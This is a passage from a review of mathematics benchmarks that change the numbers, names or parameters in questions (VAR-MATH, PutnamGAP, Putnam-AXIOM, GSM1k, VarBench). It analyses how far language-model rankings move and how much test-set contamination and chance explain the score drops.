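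### Whether reinforcement learning overfits to the numbers

Yao and colleagues read the declines as a sign that reinforcement learning fits models to particular numbers, perhaps helped by contamination. If they are right, the gain from training should be smaller on the variants. The table gives each trained model's lead over its base model in average score, in percentage points.

| Model | AMC23 originals | AMC23 variants | AIME24 originals | AIME24 variants |
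|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-2 | 21.4 | 27.2 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 24.5 | 29.5 | 13.0 | 12.4 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.7 | 31.7 | 23.2 | 14.4 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 37.0 | 49.3 | 30.7 | 31.0 |
| Light-R1 | 41.7 | 53.1 | 30.0 | 32.5 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 58.9 | 58.3 | 42.9 | 42.9 |
| SRPO-Qwen-32B | 53.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 | 39.0 |

Most of the gains do not shrink on the variants. On AMC23, all five 7B models are further ahead of their base model on the variants than on the originals, because the base model dropped by 14.2 points, more than any of them. The base model may have memorised some AMC23 questions before reinforcement learning, which would make the gains on the originals look too small. Light-R1 and Skywork-OR1 were also trained on another model's written solutions, so reinforcement learning accounts for only part of their lead.

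The exceptions are SRPO-Qwen-32B on both contests and Oat-Zero on AIME24, where it keeps only 62% of its lead. These two also have the largest score drops among the trained models on both contests. AMC23 and AIME24 share no questions, so original questions that happened to favor a model on one contest can't explain its drop on the other. Across all nine models, the correlation between the drops on the two contests is 0.59, which is not statistically significant with so few models.

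Hochlehnert and colleagues separately tested Oat-Zero on new questions, rather than old questions with new numbers. The 7B version beat its base model by 7.3 points on AIME24 but by only 0.1 on AIME25. They found similar patterns in several other models and concluded that reinforcement learning is prone to overfitting. Such a gap could arise without a model memorising any numbers if developers try many versions and release the one with the best AIME24 score, because that score is likely to be partly luck (the winner's curse).

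The pattern does not hold for every model trained this way. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports Qwen3-4B's average scores over 16 runs on four years of the AIME, before and after reinforcement learning. The gain was 8.1 points on the 2022 contest, 5.4 on 2023, 10.6 on 2024 and 13.1 on 2025. If the gain had depended on the 2024 questions, it would not have been largest in 2025. Together, the results support a narrower claim than the one in VAR-MATH's abstract: a few models did unusually well on the original questions, but gains from reinforcement learning in general did not depend on those questions.

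The size of these gains also depends on who measures them. Yao and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 10.8% on AIME24, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured it at 20.7%. Base models are sensitive to prompt format, and a poor format makes any later training look more effective. Both teams tested five of the same models, which form ten pairs. Their results order one pair differently on AIME24 and another pair differently on AMC23. Changing the numbers in the questions reversed none of these pairs in VAR-MATH.

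### What thirty questions can resolve

A model's AIME score can vary widely from run to run. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes 50 runs of each model on the 2025 contest, in which one version of DeepSeek-R1 scored from 30% to 70% and o3-mini from 70% to 100%. Hochlehnert and colleagues write that the standard deviation between runs is 5 to 15 points. The 15 must be a range rather than a standard deviation, because independent answers to 30 questions can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points. Most of the standard deviations in their AIME24 results are between 2 and 8 points. A recent review, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), treats a three-point gain from a single run as usually noise.

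More runs reduce the error in a model's score but don't remove it. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) gives standard errors on AIME24 of 1.8 points with 16 runs, 1.2 with 32 and 0.7 with 64. If each model's score has a standard error of 1.8 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 2.5, so the scores need to be about five points apart to rank the models reliably on the same questions. In VAR-MATH, the two pairs of models that switched order on AIME24 were only 3.9 and 0.7 points apart on the original questions.

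How a model chooses its words can also change its rank. Hariri and colleagues ranked 20 models by one greedy run each and compared that ranking with the one from 80 ordinary runs. Tau was 0.74 on AIME24 and 0.66 on AIME25, lower than the 0.87 between originals and variants in VAR-MATH. Part of this gap comes from chance in the single run, and the two studies tested different models.

Using several variants per template reduces the effect of luck in both the values and the answers. In *MGSM-Pro*, four of the top ten models changed rank when the number of variants rose from three to five, but the ranking changed little between five and ten. The intervals were about twice as wide with three variants as with five. The usual formula for a 95% interval would produce that difference by itself, since it allows 2.5 standard deviations either side of an average of three results and 1.2 for an average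 of five. Five variants per template is therefore a sensible choice for VAR-MATH, but the variants come from at most 24 or 25 AIME templates per year.

Some papers now leave these contests out of their main results. *CircuitLens* (2026), for example, reports AMC23 and AIME25 only in an appendix because they are so small. Another option is to pool contests. In Hariri and colleagues' study, the tau between a one-run ranking by plain accuracy and the 80-run ranking rose from 0.76 to 0.81 on single contests to 0.87 when they pooled all four into 120 questions.

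Pooling AMC23 and AIME24 into one test of 70 questions also removes most of the rank changes in VAR-MATH. The nine open models then rank in the same order on originals and variants, except that the two base models swap places. SRPO-Qwen-32B stays ahead of Light-R1, but its lead shrinks from 11 points on the originals to less than two on the variants.

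## PutnamGAP: university competition problems with new symbols and parameters

With 30 or 40 contest questions, it is hard to tell a real rank change from luck. For PutnamGAP, Hao, Wan and Zhai (2025) collected 1,051 much harder problems from the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, an annual contest for undergraduates in North America. The problems, described in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, date from 1938 to 2024, and about three-quarters require a proof. Each problem has four versions with renamed variables and one with changed parameters, for a total of 6,306 questions including the originals. Each of 18 models answered every question once.

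### Renaming and changing parameters

A 1939 problem asks for the length of the curve y² = x³ from the origin to the point where its tangent makes an angle of 45° with the x-axis. The answer is (8/27)(2√2 − 1), or about 0.54. Writing the curve as monument² = daybreak³ doesn't change the mathematics.

The version with new parameters uses the curve y⁴ = 16x⁶ and asks for the length of the curve between the points where the tangent makes angles of 30° and 60°. The method is still to differentiate to find the endpoints, then integrate along the curve. The answer is about 0.479. OpenAI's o3 solved the original. On the new version it found the right endpoints but gave the straight-line distance between them, about 0.475.

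The first of the four renamings uses helpful descriptions, such as populationDensity, and the second uses strings of unrelated words, such as walnutVioletTerrace. The third uses misleading mathematical terms, such as primeFieldOrder for an ordinary real number, and the fourth uses random strings, such as xcQ7h2ZfRw9v.

Renaming variables doesn't change a question that contains none. In a 1938 problem about the best shape for a buoy, the variables appear only in the reference solution, so all four "renamed" questions are identical to the original. Any difference in score on such problems is due to chance, and including them dilutes the measured effect of renaming.

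### Writing and grading the variants

Hao and colleagues used o3 to write the variants, although it was also one of the 18 models they tested. For the renamings, o3 proposed names and a program rejected any that the problem already used. For the new parameters, o3 reduced the reference solution to a plan, changed some of the mathematical objects, rewrote the solution step by step and derived a question from it. Five separate runs of o3 then judged the result, and all five had to accept it twice in a row. The five runs sent 64 of the 1,051 variants back for repair and eventually accepted every one. People checked a tenth of the variants and found no substantive errors.

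The team calculates that a flawed variant has less than one chance in ten billion of passing. This assumes that the five judges make independent mistakes, but they are all the same model. One of the team's case studies shows that the real risk is higher. The original problem defines three power series u, v and w and asks for a proof that u³ + v³ + w³ − 3uvw = 1. The variant changes the first term of u from 1 to 2 and asks for a proof that the expression always equals 8. The expression equals 8 at x = 0 but about 8.53 at x = 2, so the statement is false, and o3 was marked wrong for a faulty proof of it. All four case studies are problems that o3 failed in the new version, so flawed variants are probably more common among them than in the whole set.

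GPT-4o graded the answers using the reference solutions. It failed a proof for any gap, but judged calculations mainly by the final answer. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded 50 of the solutions, and any two of the three graders agreed on at least 49. Humans checked a tenth of GPT-4o's grades and found that more than 97% of the solutions it accepted were correct, and that it had accepted more than 97% of the correct solutions.

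### Score drops

The averages in this table are calculated from the published scores, and the last column counts drops that were significant at the 5% level.

| Change | Average score drop | Models with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive names | 0.8 points | 0 of 18 |
| Unrelated words | 2.7 points | 4 of 18 |
| Misleading terms | 2.9 points | 5 of 18 |
| Random strings | 3.2 points | 8 of 18 |
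| New parameters | 10.0 points | 16 of 18 |

New parameters therefore cost about four times as many points as new names. The model o3 solved 51.5% of the originals and lost 12.9 points with new parameters. The 4.7 points that the paper's latest abstract gives for renaming are its loss with random strings, the worst of the four. Its average loss over all four renamings was 2.3 points, and with descriptive names it gained 1.3. (The first version of the abstract had lower figures for o3, which don't match the results table.)

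Hao and colleagues also report how often a model fails a variant after solving the original. This happened 34% of the time with new names and 57% with new parameters. The first figure overstates the harm from renaming. Models solved 28% of the originals on average, so failing a third of those after renaming would by itself lower the average score by nearly ten points, but the average drop was only 2.4. Models must have solved about three renamed problems that they had failed as originals for every four that they solved as originals and then failed. Most of these changes on individual problems were probably due to chance.

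Two newer models lost even more points when the parameters changed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 56.6% to 32.9% on 76 problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost between 19.5 and 26.4 points in each of three runs on 87 problems, so one unlucky run doesn't explain its drop.

### How far the ranking moved

The table ranks the 18 models on the originals, on the average of the four renamings and on the new parameters.

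| Model | Originals | Rank | New names | Rank | New parameters | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 1 | 73.8% | 1 | 63.5% | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | 2 | 56.7% | 2 | 45.5% | 2 |
| o3 | 51.5% | 3 | 49.2% | 3 | 38.6% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.8% | 4 | 40.0% | 4.5 | 27.6% | 5 |
| o4-mini | 41.5% | 5 | 40.0% | 4.5 | 29.1% | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28.6% | 6 | 25.8% | 7 | 19.2% | 6 |
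| Qwen3 | 28.2% | 7 | 27.5% | 6 | 14.9% | 7 |
| Kimi K2 | 27.2% | 8 | 24.2% | 8 | 12.8% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5% | 9 | 22.1% | 10 | 13.8% | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.9% | 10 | 22.3% | 9 | 14.8% | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 11 | 19.3% | 11 | 11.1% | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19.8% | 12 | 16.5% | 12 | 6.6% | 15 |
| Llama 4 | 15.7% | 13 | 13.6% | 14 | 7.3% | 13 |
| DeepSeek-Prover | 15.5% | 14 | 13.9% | 13 | 9.2% | 12 |
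| GPT-4.1 nano | 8.8% | 15 | 7.3% | 15 | 6.8% | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 6.5% | 16 | 5.3% | 16 | 3.0% | 17 |
| Mistral | 5.5% | 17 | 5.1% | 17 | 3.9% | 16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.3% | 18 | 3.1% | 18 | 1.7% | 18 |

Renaming barely changes the ranking. Three of the 153 pairs of models swap order and one becomes tied, which gives a Spearman's rho of 0.99 and a Kendall's tau of 0.96. No model moves more than one place, whether the renamings are combined or taken separately. The models in each pair that swaps scored within 1.6 points of each other on the original problems.

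Claude Opus 4 falls below GPT-4.1 under three of the four renamings, possibly in part because it stopped working on some problems early. With misleading names, 63% of its failures on problems it had solved before were answers that were very short or much shorter than its original solution. GPT-4.1 had no such failures with those names.

With new parameters, nine pairs of models flip, rho is 0.97 and tau is 0.88. If the new parameters reduced every model's odds of a right answer by the same factor, chance alone would produce about four flips, again based on Wang's rule of thumb for the errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rank changes the most, from 12th to 15th, and the model is in three of the nine flips.

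Flash-Lite's fall is too large to be chance. It was 4.3 points ahead of DeepSeek-Prover on the originals and 2.6 points behind on the variants, and both gaps are more than three standard errors. It also led GPT-4.1 nano by 11 points on the originals but was just behind it on the variants. A leaderboard based on the original problems would have poorly predicted how Flash-Lite compares with these two models on the variants.

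The test for unequal drops gives a clearer result here than on GSM-Symbolic. With drops measured in odds, the total is 46. Equal drops would give about 17 and would exceed 28 only 5% of the time. Without Flash-Lite, the total is 30, still above the corresponding 5% threshold of 26. So new parameters affect some models more than others, though most of the order survives.

One possible reason, unrelated to memorisation, is that the OpenAI model that wrote the variants chose problems or phrasing that suited other OpenAI models. OpenAI's seven models kept about 57% of their odds of a right answer, while the other eleven kept about 47%. The difference is nearly four standard errors if the models' errors are independent, but models from one company may well share strengths, and this pattern was noticed only after the results were in.

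### Strong and weak models

The ranking holds better among the stronger models. With new parameters, two of the 36 pairs among the nine models that scored highest on the original problems switch order, and rho is 0.97. Among the nine that scored lowest, five of the 36 pairs switch order, and rho is 0.87.

Much of the ranking's stability comes from the gaps between models' scores. The top four are at least 8.6 points apart on the original problems, so they stay in order even when their scores drop by very different amounts. In the middle of the table, five models score between 24.9% and 28.6%. Three of the ten pairs among them change order, and rho for the five is only 0.6.

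Very low scores also hide differences among the weakest models. GPT-4o mini solved 4.3% of the original problems, so it couldn't lose ten points. It lost only 2.6 points, but its odds of a right answer fell by more than the average model's. GPT-4.1 nano lost 2.2 points on Putnam problems with random strings as names. The same change lowered its score by 21.4 points on a set of harder MATH problems, where its original score was higher.

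The ranks of the weakest models depend on a few problems. With new parameters, Mistral solved about 41 problems and GPT-4o about 32, a gap of 0.9 percentage points. If 3% of the accepted solutions were wrong, the average model's score would be about half a point too high, so grading errors could account for much of the gap.

### Whether new parameters make the problems harder

A Putnam problem often depends on values that happen to make the algebra work out. In the 1938 problem, a buoy consists of a cylinder and two cones, all of the same height, and the solver must find the shape with the greatest volume for a given surface area. The best ratio of height to radius is 2/√5. In the variant, the buoy has only one cone, half as tall as the cylinder, and its flat base counts as part of the surface. Both solutions follow the same five steps, but in the variant the solver has to eliminate a square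 root and then solve 15k³ − 32k² + 96k − 128 = 0, where k is the ratio of the cylinder's height to its radius. This cubic has no neat answer, and the best ratio is about 1.552.

Other variants are more general than the originals. One original lets solvers choose between a proof about 4 × 4 determinants and a problem about quadratics, and o3 chose the quadratics. The variant removes the choice and asks for several results about 5 × 5 determinants. This is a different and harder problem, so failing it does not show that o3 had memorised the original.

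In the latest version of their paper, Hao and colleagues test this objection in two ways. DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared the difficulty of the problems in all 1,051 pairs, with no information about which was the original or how any model had scored. It rated 487 variants harder than the original, 27 easier and 537 about the same. For those 537 pairs, the average score fell from 21.5% on the originals to 18.1% on the variants, a drop of 3.4 points (95% interval 2.1 to 4.8). Renaming lowered the average score on the same problems by at most 2.0 points.

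The second check kept only the 333 pairs in which the question and the reference solution each stayed between half and twice their original length. Scores on these pairs fell by an average of 5.6 points. In both checks, 17 of the 18 models scored lower on the variants.

The team concludes that greater difficulty explains part of the drop but not all of it. That is fair, but the part it explains looks large. Scores fell by ten points overall but by only 3.4 on the 537 pairs, which implies a drop of about 17 on the rest. Part of that contrast arises because models did better on the other originals, so their scores had further to fall, but the contrast remains large when measured in odds. A language model's judgement of difficulty is also imperfect, so some of the 537 variants may be harder than their originals too.

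Greater difficulty could also change the order if some models handle long algebra or more general statements better than others, but that would be a real difference in ability rather than a sign of memorisation. The paper gives only averages for the 537 pairs, so it is unclear whether Flash-Lite would still fall on them.

### Putnam-AXIOM, a smaller test

*Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) has 522 problems from the same competition, 100 of which have templates that can produce any number of variants. For 63 of these, only the variable names and the wording change, so the answer stays the same. The other 37 also get new constants. One problem is to count the points in a grid that can't be the end of a certain kind of spiral. Changing the grid's limit from 2,011 to 4,680 changes the answer from 10,053 to 23,398.

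The team tested models on five sets of variants and also ran the 100 original problems five times. Of the 21 models in the results table, 18 scored lower on the variants, two scored the same and one scored higher. The average drop was 4.5 points. In the table, o1-preview scored 51% on the 100 originals and 43% on their variants, a drop of eight points. The abstract reports a drop of 19.6 points from 41.9% for the same model, but 41.9% is its score on all 522 problems.

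That is a relative drop of 16% for o1-preview and 27% for GPT-4o. An earlier submission of *Putnam-AXIOM* had templates for only 52 problems and reported relative drops of 30% and 44%. The choice of problems therefore has a large effect on the result.

The ranking changes more than in PutnamGAP. Rho is 0.82, tau is 0.67 and 30 of the 210 pairs of models switch order. Gemma-7B-Instruct falls the furthest, from a tie for 11th to a tie for 19th. But 16 of the 21 models solved fewer than 20 of the 100 originals, and Gemma went from 11 right answers to two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises from fourth to second. It was five points behind the second-place model on the original problems and three points ahead of that model on the altered ones. The standard error of such a gap is about 4.6 points for single runs and somewhat less for averages of five, so its rise could easily be luck.

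Gulati and colleagues report that, for ten models, the 95% intervals on the originals and the variants don't overlap. These intervals support the claim that several models did worse on the variants of these 100 problems. They don't account for the choice of problems or compare the models' drops, so they can't establish a rank change. The team lists limited statistical power among the benchmark's weaknesses.

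Gulati and colleagues also trained a model on the original problems to imitate contamination. Its score rose from 23% to 80% on the originals and from 12% to 33% on the variants. Among the other models in the table, it would have moved from fifth place to first on the originals and from sixth to second on the variants. The contaminated model would therefore have ranked only one place lower on the variants than on the originals. One reason may be that a memorised answer is still correct for 63 of the 100 variants.

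## Models that saw the original questions in training

On most of the benchmarks so far, the models ranked in the same order with new numbers in the questions. The order should change when one model has memorised the original questions and the others have not.

### What memorising a tenth of a test is worth

Suppose models P and Q would each solve 80% of a 1,000-question test they had never seen, but Q has memorised the answers to a random 100 of the questions. Q would have solved 80 of those anyway, so memorising them adds 20 right answers and raises its score on the original questions to 82%. New numbers make the memorised answers useless, and Q's score falls back to 80%. The table adds three models that have memorised nothing and leaves out chance variation in the scores.

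| Model | Originals | Rank | Variants | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 83% | 1 | 83% | 1 |
| Q (memorised 10%) | 82% | 2 | 80% | 4.5 |
| S | 81.5% | 3 | 81.5% | 2 |
| T | 81% | 4 | 81% | 3 |
| P | 80% | 5 | 80% | 4.5 |

In general, a model with true score a that has memorised a share m of the test scores a + m(1 − a) on the original questions. It overtakes an uncontaminated rival with a higher true score b only if m is more than (b − a)/(1 − a). A model with a true score of 80% must memorise more than 10% of the test to pass a rival at 82%, and more than 25% to pass one at 85%. Memorising a tenth of the test adds five points to the score of a model at 50%, but only half a point to that of a model at 95%.

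Q's two extra points are hard to detect. By Wang's rule of thumb, the difference between two scores near 80% has a standard error of 1.3 points even on 1,000 questions. In the earlier example with 100 templates, two models' score drops had to differ by 6.3 points to be significant. Q would have to memorise almost a third of the test to produce a difference that large, so a study with 30 to 100 templates would miss most contamination on Q's scale.

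### GSM1k: new questions in the style of GSM8K

Researchers can look for memorisation by writing new questions instead of changing old ones. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new questions modelled on GSM8K, which people wrote without help from language models. The team matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K.

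The new questions seem to match GSM8K's well. People who saw four GSM8K questions and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Other people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K questions in 15 minutes, or 4.4 new ones, so the new questions are probably no harder.

Of the 63 models in the results table, 52 scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and the average drop was 2.1 points. The drop varied a lot by model family.

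| Family | Models | Average score drop | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 2 | 5.8 points | 3.5 to 8.0 |
| Xwin-Math | 3 | 5.3 points | 3.4 to 6.4 |
| Phi | 6 | 3.8 points | 1.1 to 6.3 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 3.5 points | 1.1 to 6.2 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | 10 | 2.3 points | −0.1 to 3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 4 | 0.1 points | −1.2 to 0.9 |
| Gemini | 4 | −0.7 points | −3.8 to 0.6 |
| Claude | 4 | −0.8 points | −2.2 to 0.9 |

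The leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Either their developers had kept GSM8K out of the training data, or the models were good enough to solve new questions whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd for a company to protect only its largest model from contamination. The formula above also supports this explanation, because memorisation adds little to a score that is already high.

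The rankings on GSM8K and GSM1k are nearly the same, with a Spearman's rho of 0.99. Only 45 of the 1,953 pairs of models change order. Eight of those pairs include Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, a small model specialised in mathematics, which falls from 12th to 20th. It led Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.9 points on GSM8K and trailed it by 8.1 on GSM1k. Its score drops by 7.2 points, about three standard errors more than the average drop, and chance would rarely produce such a large difference even in the most extreme of 63 models. Yi-6B-Chat lost more, 8.0 points, but fell only from 41st to 45th because the scores of the models ranked near it were further apart.

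To see whether memorisation explained the drops, the team measured how probable each model found the GSM8K test text. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and this tends to be higher for text it trained on. Models that gave the test text a higher probability per character tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. (The abstract calls this figure r², while the analysis section reports it as the correlation itself.)

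Some models are exceptions to this pattern. The base version of Mixtral-8x22B gave the text the lowest probability of any model and the instruction-tuned version gave it the highest, yet their scores dropped by almost the same amount, 2.0 and 2.6 points. Math-Shepherd, another exception, gave the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that information about GSM8K solutions reached it indirectly, through a second model that graded its reasoning steps during training. Developers may also collect practice problems that resemble a benchmark, or release whichever version of a model scores best on it. Both would inflate a model's rank even if its training data contained no test questions.

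### VarBench: memorisation or harder arithmetic

*VarBench* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2024) changed the numbers in GSM8K's test questions. A language model wrote the templates for the new versions, and people corrected 15% of the answer formulas and about 60% of the value ranges. Fifteen models answered five sets of these variants. Their scores dropped by 27.5 points on average, and GPT-4o's fell from 81.6% to 62.1%. The team concluded that many of the models had probably been trained on GSM8K.

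Memorisation is unlikely to be the main explanation for the drops on VarBench, given the results from GSM1k. The six models tested in both studies lost an average of 28.5 points on VarBench's variants, which put new numbers in old questions, and 3.5 points on GSM1k's new questions. A memorised answer doesn't help with either kind of question, so memorisation should have caused similar drops in both studies.

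Harder arithmetic is a better explanation for most of the difference. In one original question, Marisa gets $5 a day, buys four lollipops at 25 cents each and saves the change for five days. The last step is 4 × 5 = 20. In the variant she gets $68 a day, buys five lollipops at 52 cents and saves for 76 days, so the last step is 65.4 × 76 = 4,970.4. (The model in this example made a different mistake. It multiplied the cost of the lollipops by 76 and forgot the pocket money.)

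VarBench's ranking changed more than most. Rho was 0.92, Kendall's tau was 0.81, and ten of the 105 pairs of models switched order. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Yi-1.5 9B each rose three places, and SeaLLM fell three. Some of these changes are far too large to be due to chance. SeaLLM led DeepSeekMath by 14.5 points on the original questions and trailed it by 2.1 on the variants, and the standard error of such a difference is a little over one point.

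The models also differ in how much of their odds of a right answer they kept on VarBench. SeaLLM, OpenChat, Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3 8B Instruct kept about a fifth, while DeepSeekMath and the two Yi models kept between 34% and 40%. Unequal contamination could explain these differences, but so could unequal skill with large numbers. For Llama 3 8B, unequal skill looks more likely. The instruction-tuned version kept 21% of its odds on VarBench and the base version kept 35%, but the two were closer on GSM1k, where the numbers were no larger than usual, at 73% and 81%.

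In *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025) later varied the arithmetic deliberately. They made 2,000 variants of each of 250 GSM8K questions, half with numbers up to 99 and half with numbers up to 9,999. Pure calculation errors made up 25% of the models' mistakes on the original questions, 59% with the smaller numbers and 72% with the larger ones. The six models kept their order with the smaller numbers, but WizardMath rose from fifth to third with the larger ones.

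Extra arithmetic training can shrink the drop in score on questions with new numbers without removing any contamination. In *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models* (2025), a model lost 44.4% of its score when the numbers changed, while the same model with extra arithmetic training lost 25.9%.

Evidence from inside the models is also inconclusive. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) describes an experiment that weakened a pattern of internal activity linked to reasoning in four models. Scores fell more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. This might be because the models answered GSM8K partly from memory, or because GSM-Symbolic's larger numbers make its questions depend more on whatever the experiment weakened.

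### Qwen2.5-Math and the missing halves of questions

A model's ability to recite test questions is more direct evidence of contamination than a drop in its score. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models only the first 60% of a question and checked whether they could produce the rest word for word. The table shows how often they did. MATH-500 is a widely used selection of 500 MATH test questions. The version of LiveMathBench used here dates from May 2025, after all three models were released.

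| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (83 questions) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. Llama's low scores show that the endings were not easy to guess, and Qwen's zeros on newer tests show that it was not unusually good at guessing them. Qwen had almost certainly seen many of the older questions, often with solutions. This fits its fall of 4.5 places on RV-Bench's MATH variants and its large drop on AMC23 in VAR-MATH.

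The finding mattered most for research on reinforcement learning, because the surprising gains from random rewards had come mainly from Qwen2.5 models on tests such as MATH-500. Rewarding wrong answers also helped these models, while Llama models gained little or nothing from either kind of reward. One explanation was that Qwen was so strong at mathematics that almost any training brought out its ability. Wu and colleagues suspected that the training brought out memorised answers instead.

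They tested this on random arithmetic expressions, such as 45² − (94/6)/(…) + 81², which no model could have seen. On problems with five or ten steps, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math. Random or wrong rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and reversing the correct rewards made performance collapse. They concluded that contamination explained the earlier gains, and recommended that researchers use uncontaminated tests and more than one model family.

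The conclusion is plausible, but contamination was not the only difference in the comparison. Long calculations are unlike competition problems, and the reward depended on how close an answer was, not only on whether it was right. Much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 also came from formatting. The standard chat template lowered the untrained model's score, and without it that model scored about as well as the trained one. Scoring the randomly rewarded models on MATH questions with changed numbers would test the conclusion more directly.

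### Contaminating models on purpose

Researchers have to infer what a public model saw in training. Some teams have avoided this by adding the test questions to the training data themselves.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With around 100 copies, scores on the original questions jumped to near the maximum. When the team changed the numbers in the questions, models that had seen up to 316 copies scored 0.00%, the same as models that had seen none. On a leaderboard, the contaminated models would have fallen from near the top to the bottom.

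This is the clearest case of variants working as intended, but it is also an easy one. The largest model had 344 million parameters and could do almost no mathematics, so it had no other way to solve the questions when its memorised answers no longer applied. A capable model would still solve many of the variants.

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, ran an experiment closer to the example of P and Q. They trained pairs of otherwise identical models on another 25 billion tokens of text, and one model in each pair also got five copies of the GSM8K test near the start. By the end of this stage, the contaminated model's lead had almost disappeared. After further training on clean practice questions, the lead returned, usually at between two and four points.

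Whether the lead carried over to altered questions depended on the kind of training. The team used GSM-Plus, which alters GSM8K questions by changing their numbers, among other edits. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written solutions, the contaminated models led on GSM8K but had almost no extra advantage on GSM-Plus. After reinforcement learning, they led on both, though by less on GSM-Plus, so some of what they had gained from the test questions apparently helped on other questions too. The differences are small, and the error bars don't include the variation between training runs, so the comparison needs repeating.

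Rewording the questions gives similar results with more models. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) reanalysed results for versions of Llama 2 that another team had trained on benchmark questions. It placed these models among 47 public ones on GSM8K and compared the ranking on the original questions with the ranking on paraphrases.

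| Extra training | Rank change |
|---|---|
| Test questions, high learning rate | 17 down |
| Test questions, standard settings | 10 down |
| Test questions, one pass | 4 down |
| Test questions, low learning rate | 1 up |
| Official training questions only | 2 up |
| Paraphrased test questions | 3 up |

Heavy contamination can badly distort a model's rank, while lighter contamination may have little visible effect. Changing the numbers should expose a memorised answer more reliably than paraphrasing the question does.

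Other ways of updating a benchmark have done less well. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, contaminated ten models and tried 20 methods of updating the questions, including paraphrase, translation and having a language model write new ones. For each updated question, they checked whether contamination with the original had changed the model's result. No method was significantly better on all five benchmarks than leaving the questions unchanged. They didn't test number templates, so their result is a reason for caution about updated benchmarks in general.

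### When every model has seen the test

If all the models have memorised the same share m of a test, each one's score rises from a to m + (1 − m)a, which keeps their order the same for any m below 1. With half the test memorised, models that would otherwise score 80% and 70% would score 90% and 85%. Changing the numbers and names would lower both scores without changing the ranking, so a stable ranking is not evidence that the models didn't see the original questions in training.

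Shared contamination makes luck more important to the ranking. If two models have memorised the same half of the test, the gap between their scores halves, but the chance error in that gap shrinks by only about 30%.

The public models that Xiao and Cheng studied fit this pattern. Across four benchmarks, the 47 models' rankings on original and paraphrased questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. On newly generated questions, the correlation was still 0.972. Xiao and Cheng conclude that any contamination was mostly shared among the models.

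Xiao and Cheng also checked each model on each benchmark, because a high correlation across a large table can hide one badly misplaced model. In three of the 188 cases, a model did unusually well on the original questions compared with both paraphrased and new ones. The largest gap was for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K. Relative to the typical model, its advantage on the originals was 16.4 points over paraphrases and 6.1 points over new questions.

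### Training on the variants

Variants can also end up in training data. A template can produce the thousands of questions with checkable answers that reinforcement learning needs. GSM-Symbolic is already available through Reasoning Gym, a library of generated tasks for this kind of training, and *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) uses that version. *DVD* (2026) calls the problem "variant contamination" and notes that it commonly arises when developers rewrite existing questions to get more training data.

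Suppose Q had practised on thousands of variants of its 100 questions instead of memorising the original answers, and could now solve those questions with any numbers. It would score 82% and rank second on both the originals and the variants, even though it is no better than P at other questions. The Llama 2 model trained on paraphrases behaved much like this, rising three places when the test switched to paraphrases. Xiao and Cheng could detect this kind of training only by using newly generated questions. The deliberately contaminated model in Putnam-AXIOM kept much of its advantage even without practising on variants.

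Training a model on variants isn't cheating if it teaches a skill that works elsewhere, but it may not teach one. In *MATHEMAGIC*, O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) generated arithmetic questions with altered rules, such as a plus sign that means multiplication, and asked models to work out the rule from examples. Fine-tuning on some of the rules gave modest gains on new questions with the same rules, but no meaningful gain on most of the other rules. A test that changed only the numbers would have made the training look more successful than it was.

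## Variants chosen to be hard, and models close to a perfect score

Changing the numbers in questions can only change the ranking of models that get some of the questions wrong. The strongest models now make very few mistakes on grade-school questions, with either the original numbers or new ones, so random variants are a poor way to tell these models apart. Some researchers have responded by searching for the values that are hardest for a model. Others have added text to the questions or replaced them with harder ones.

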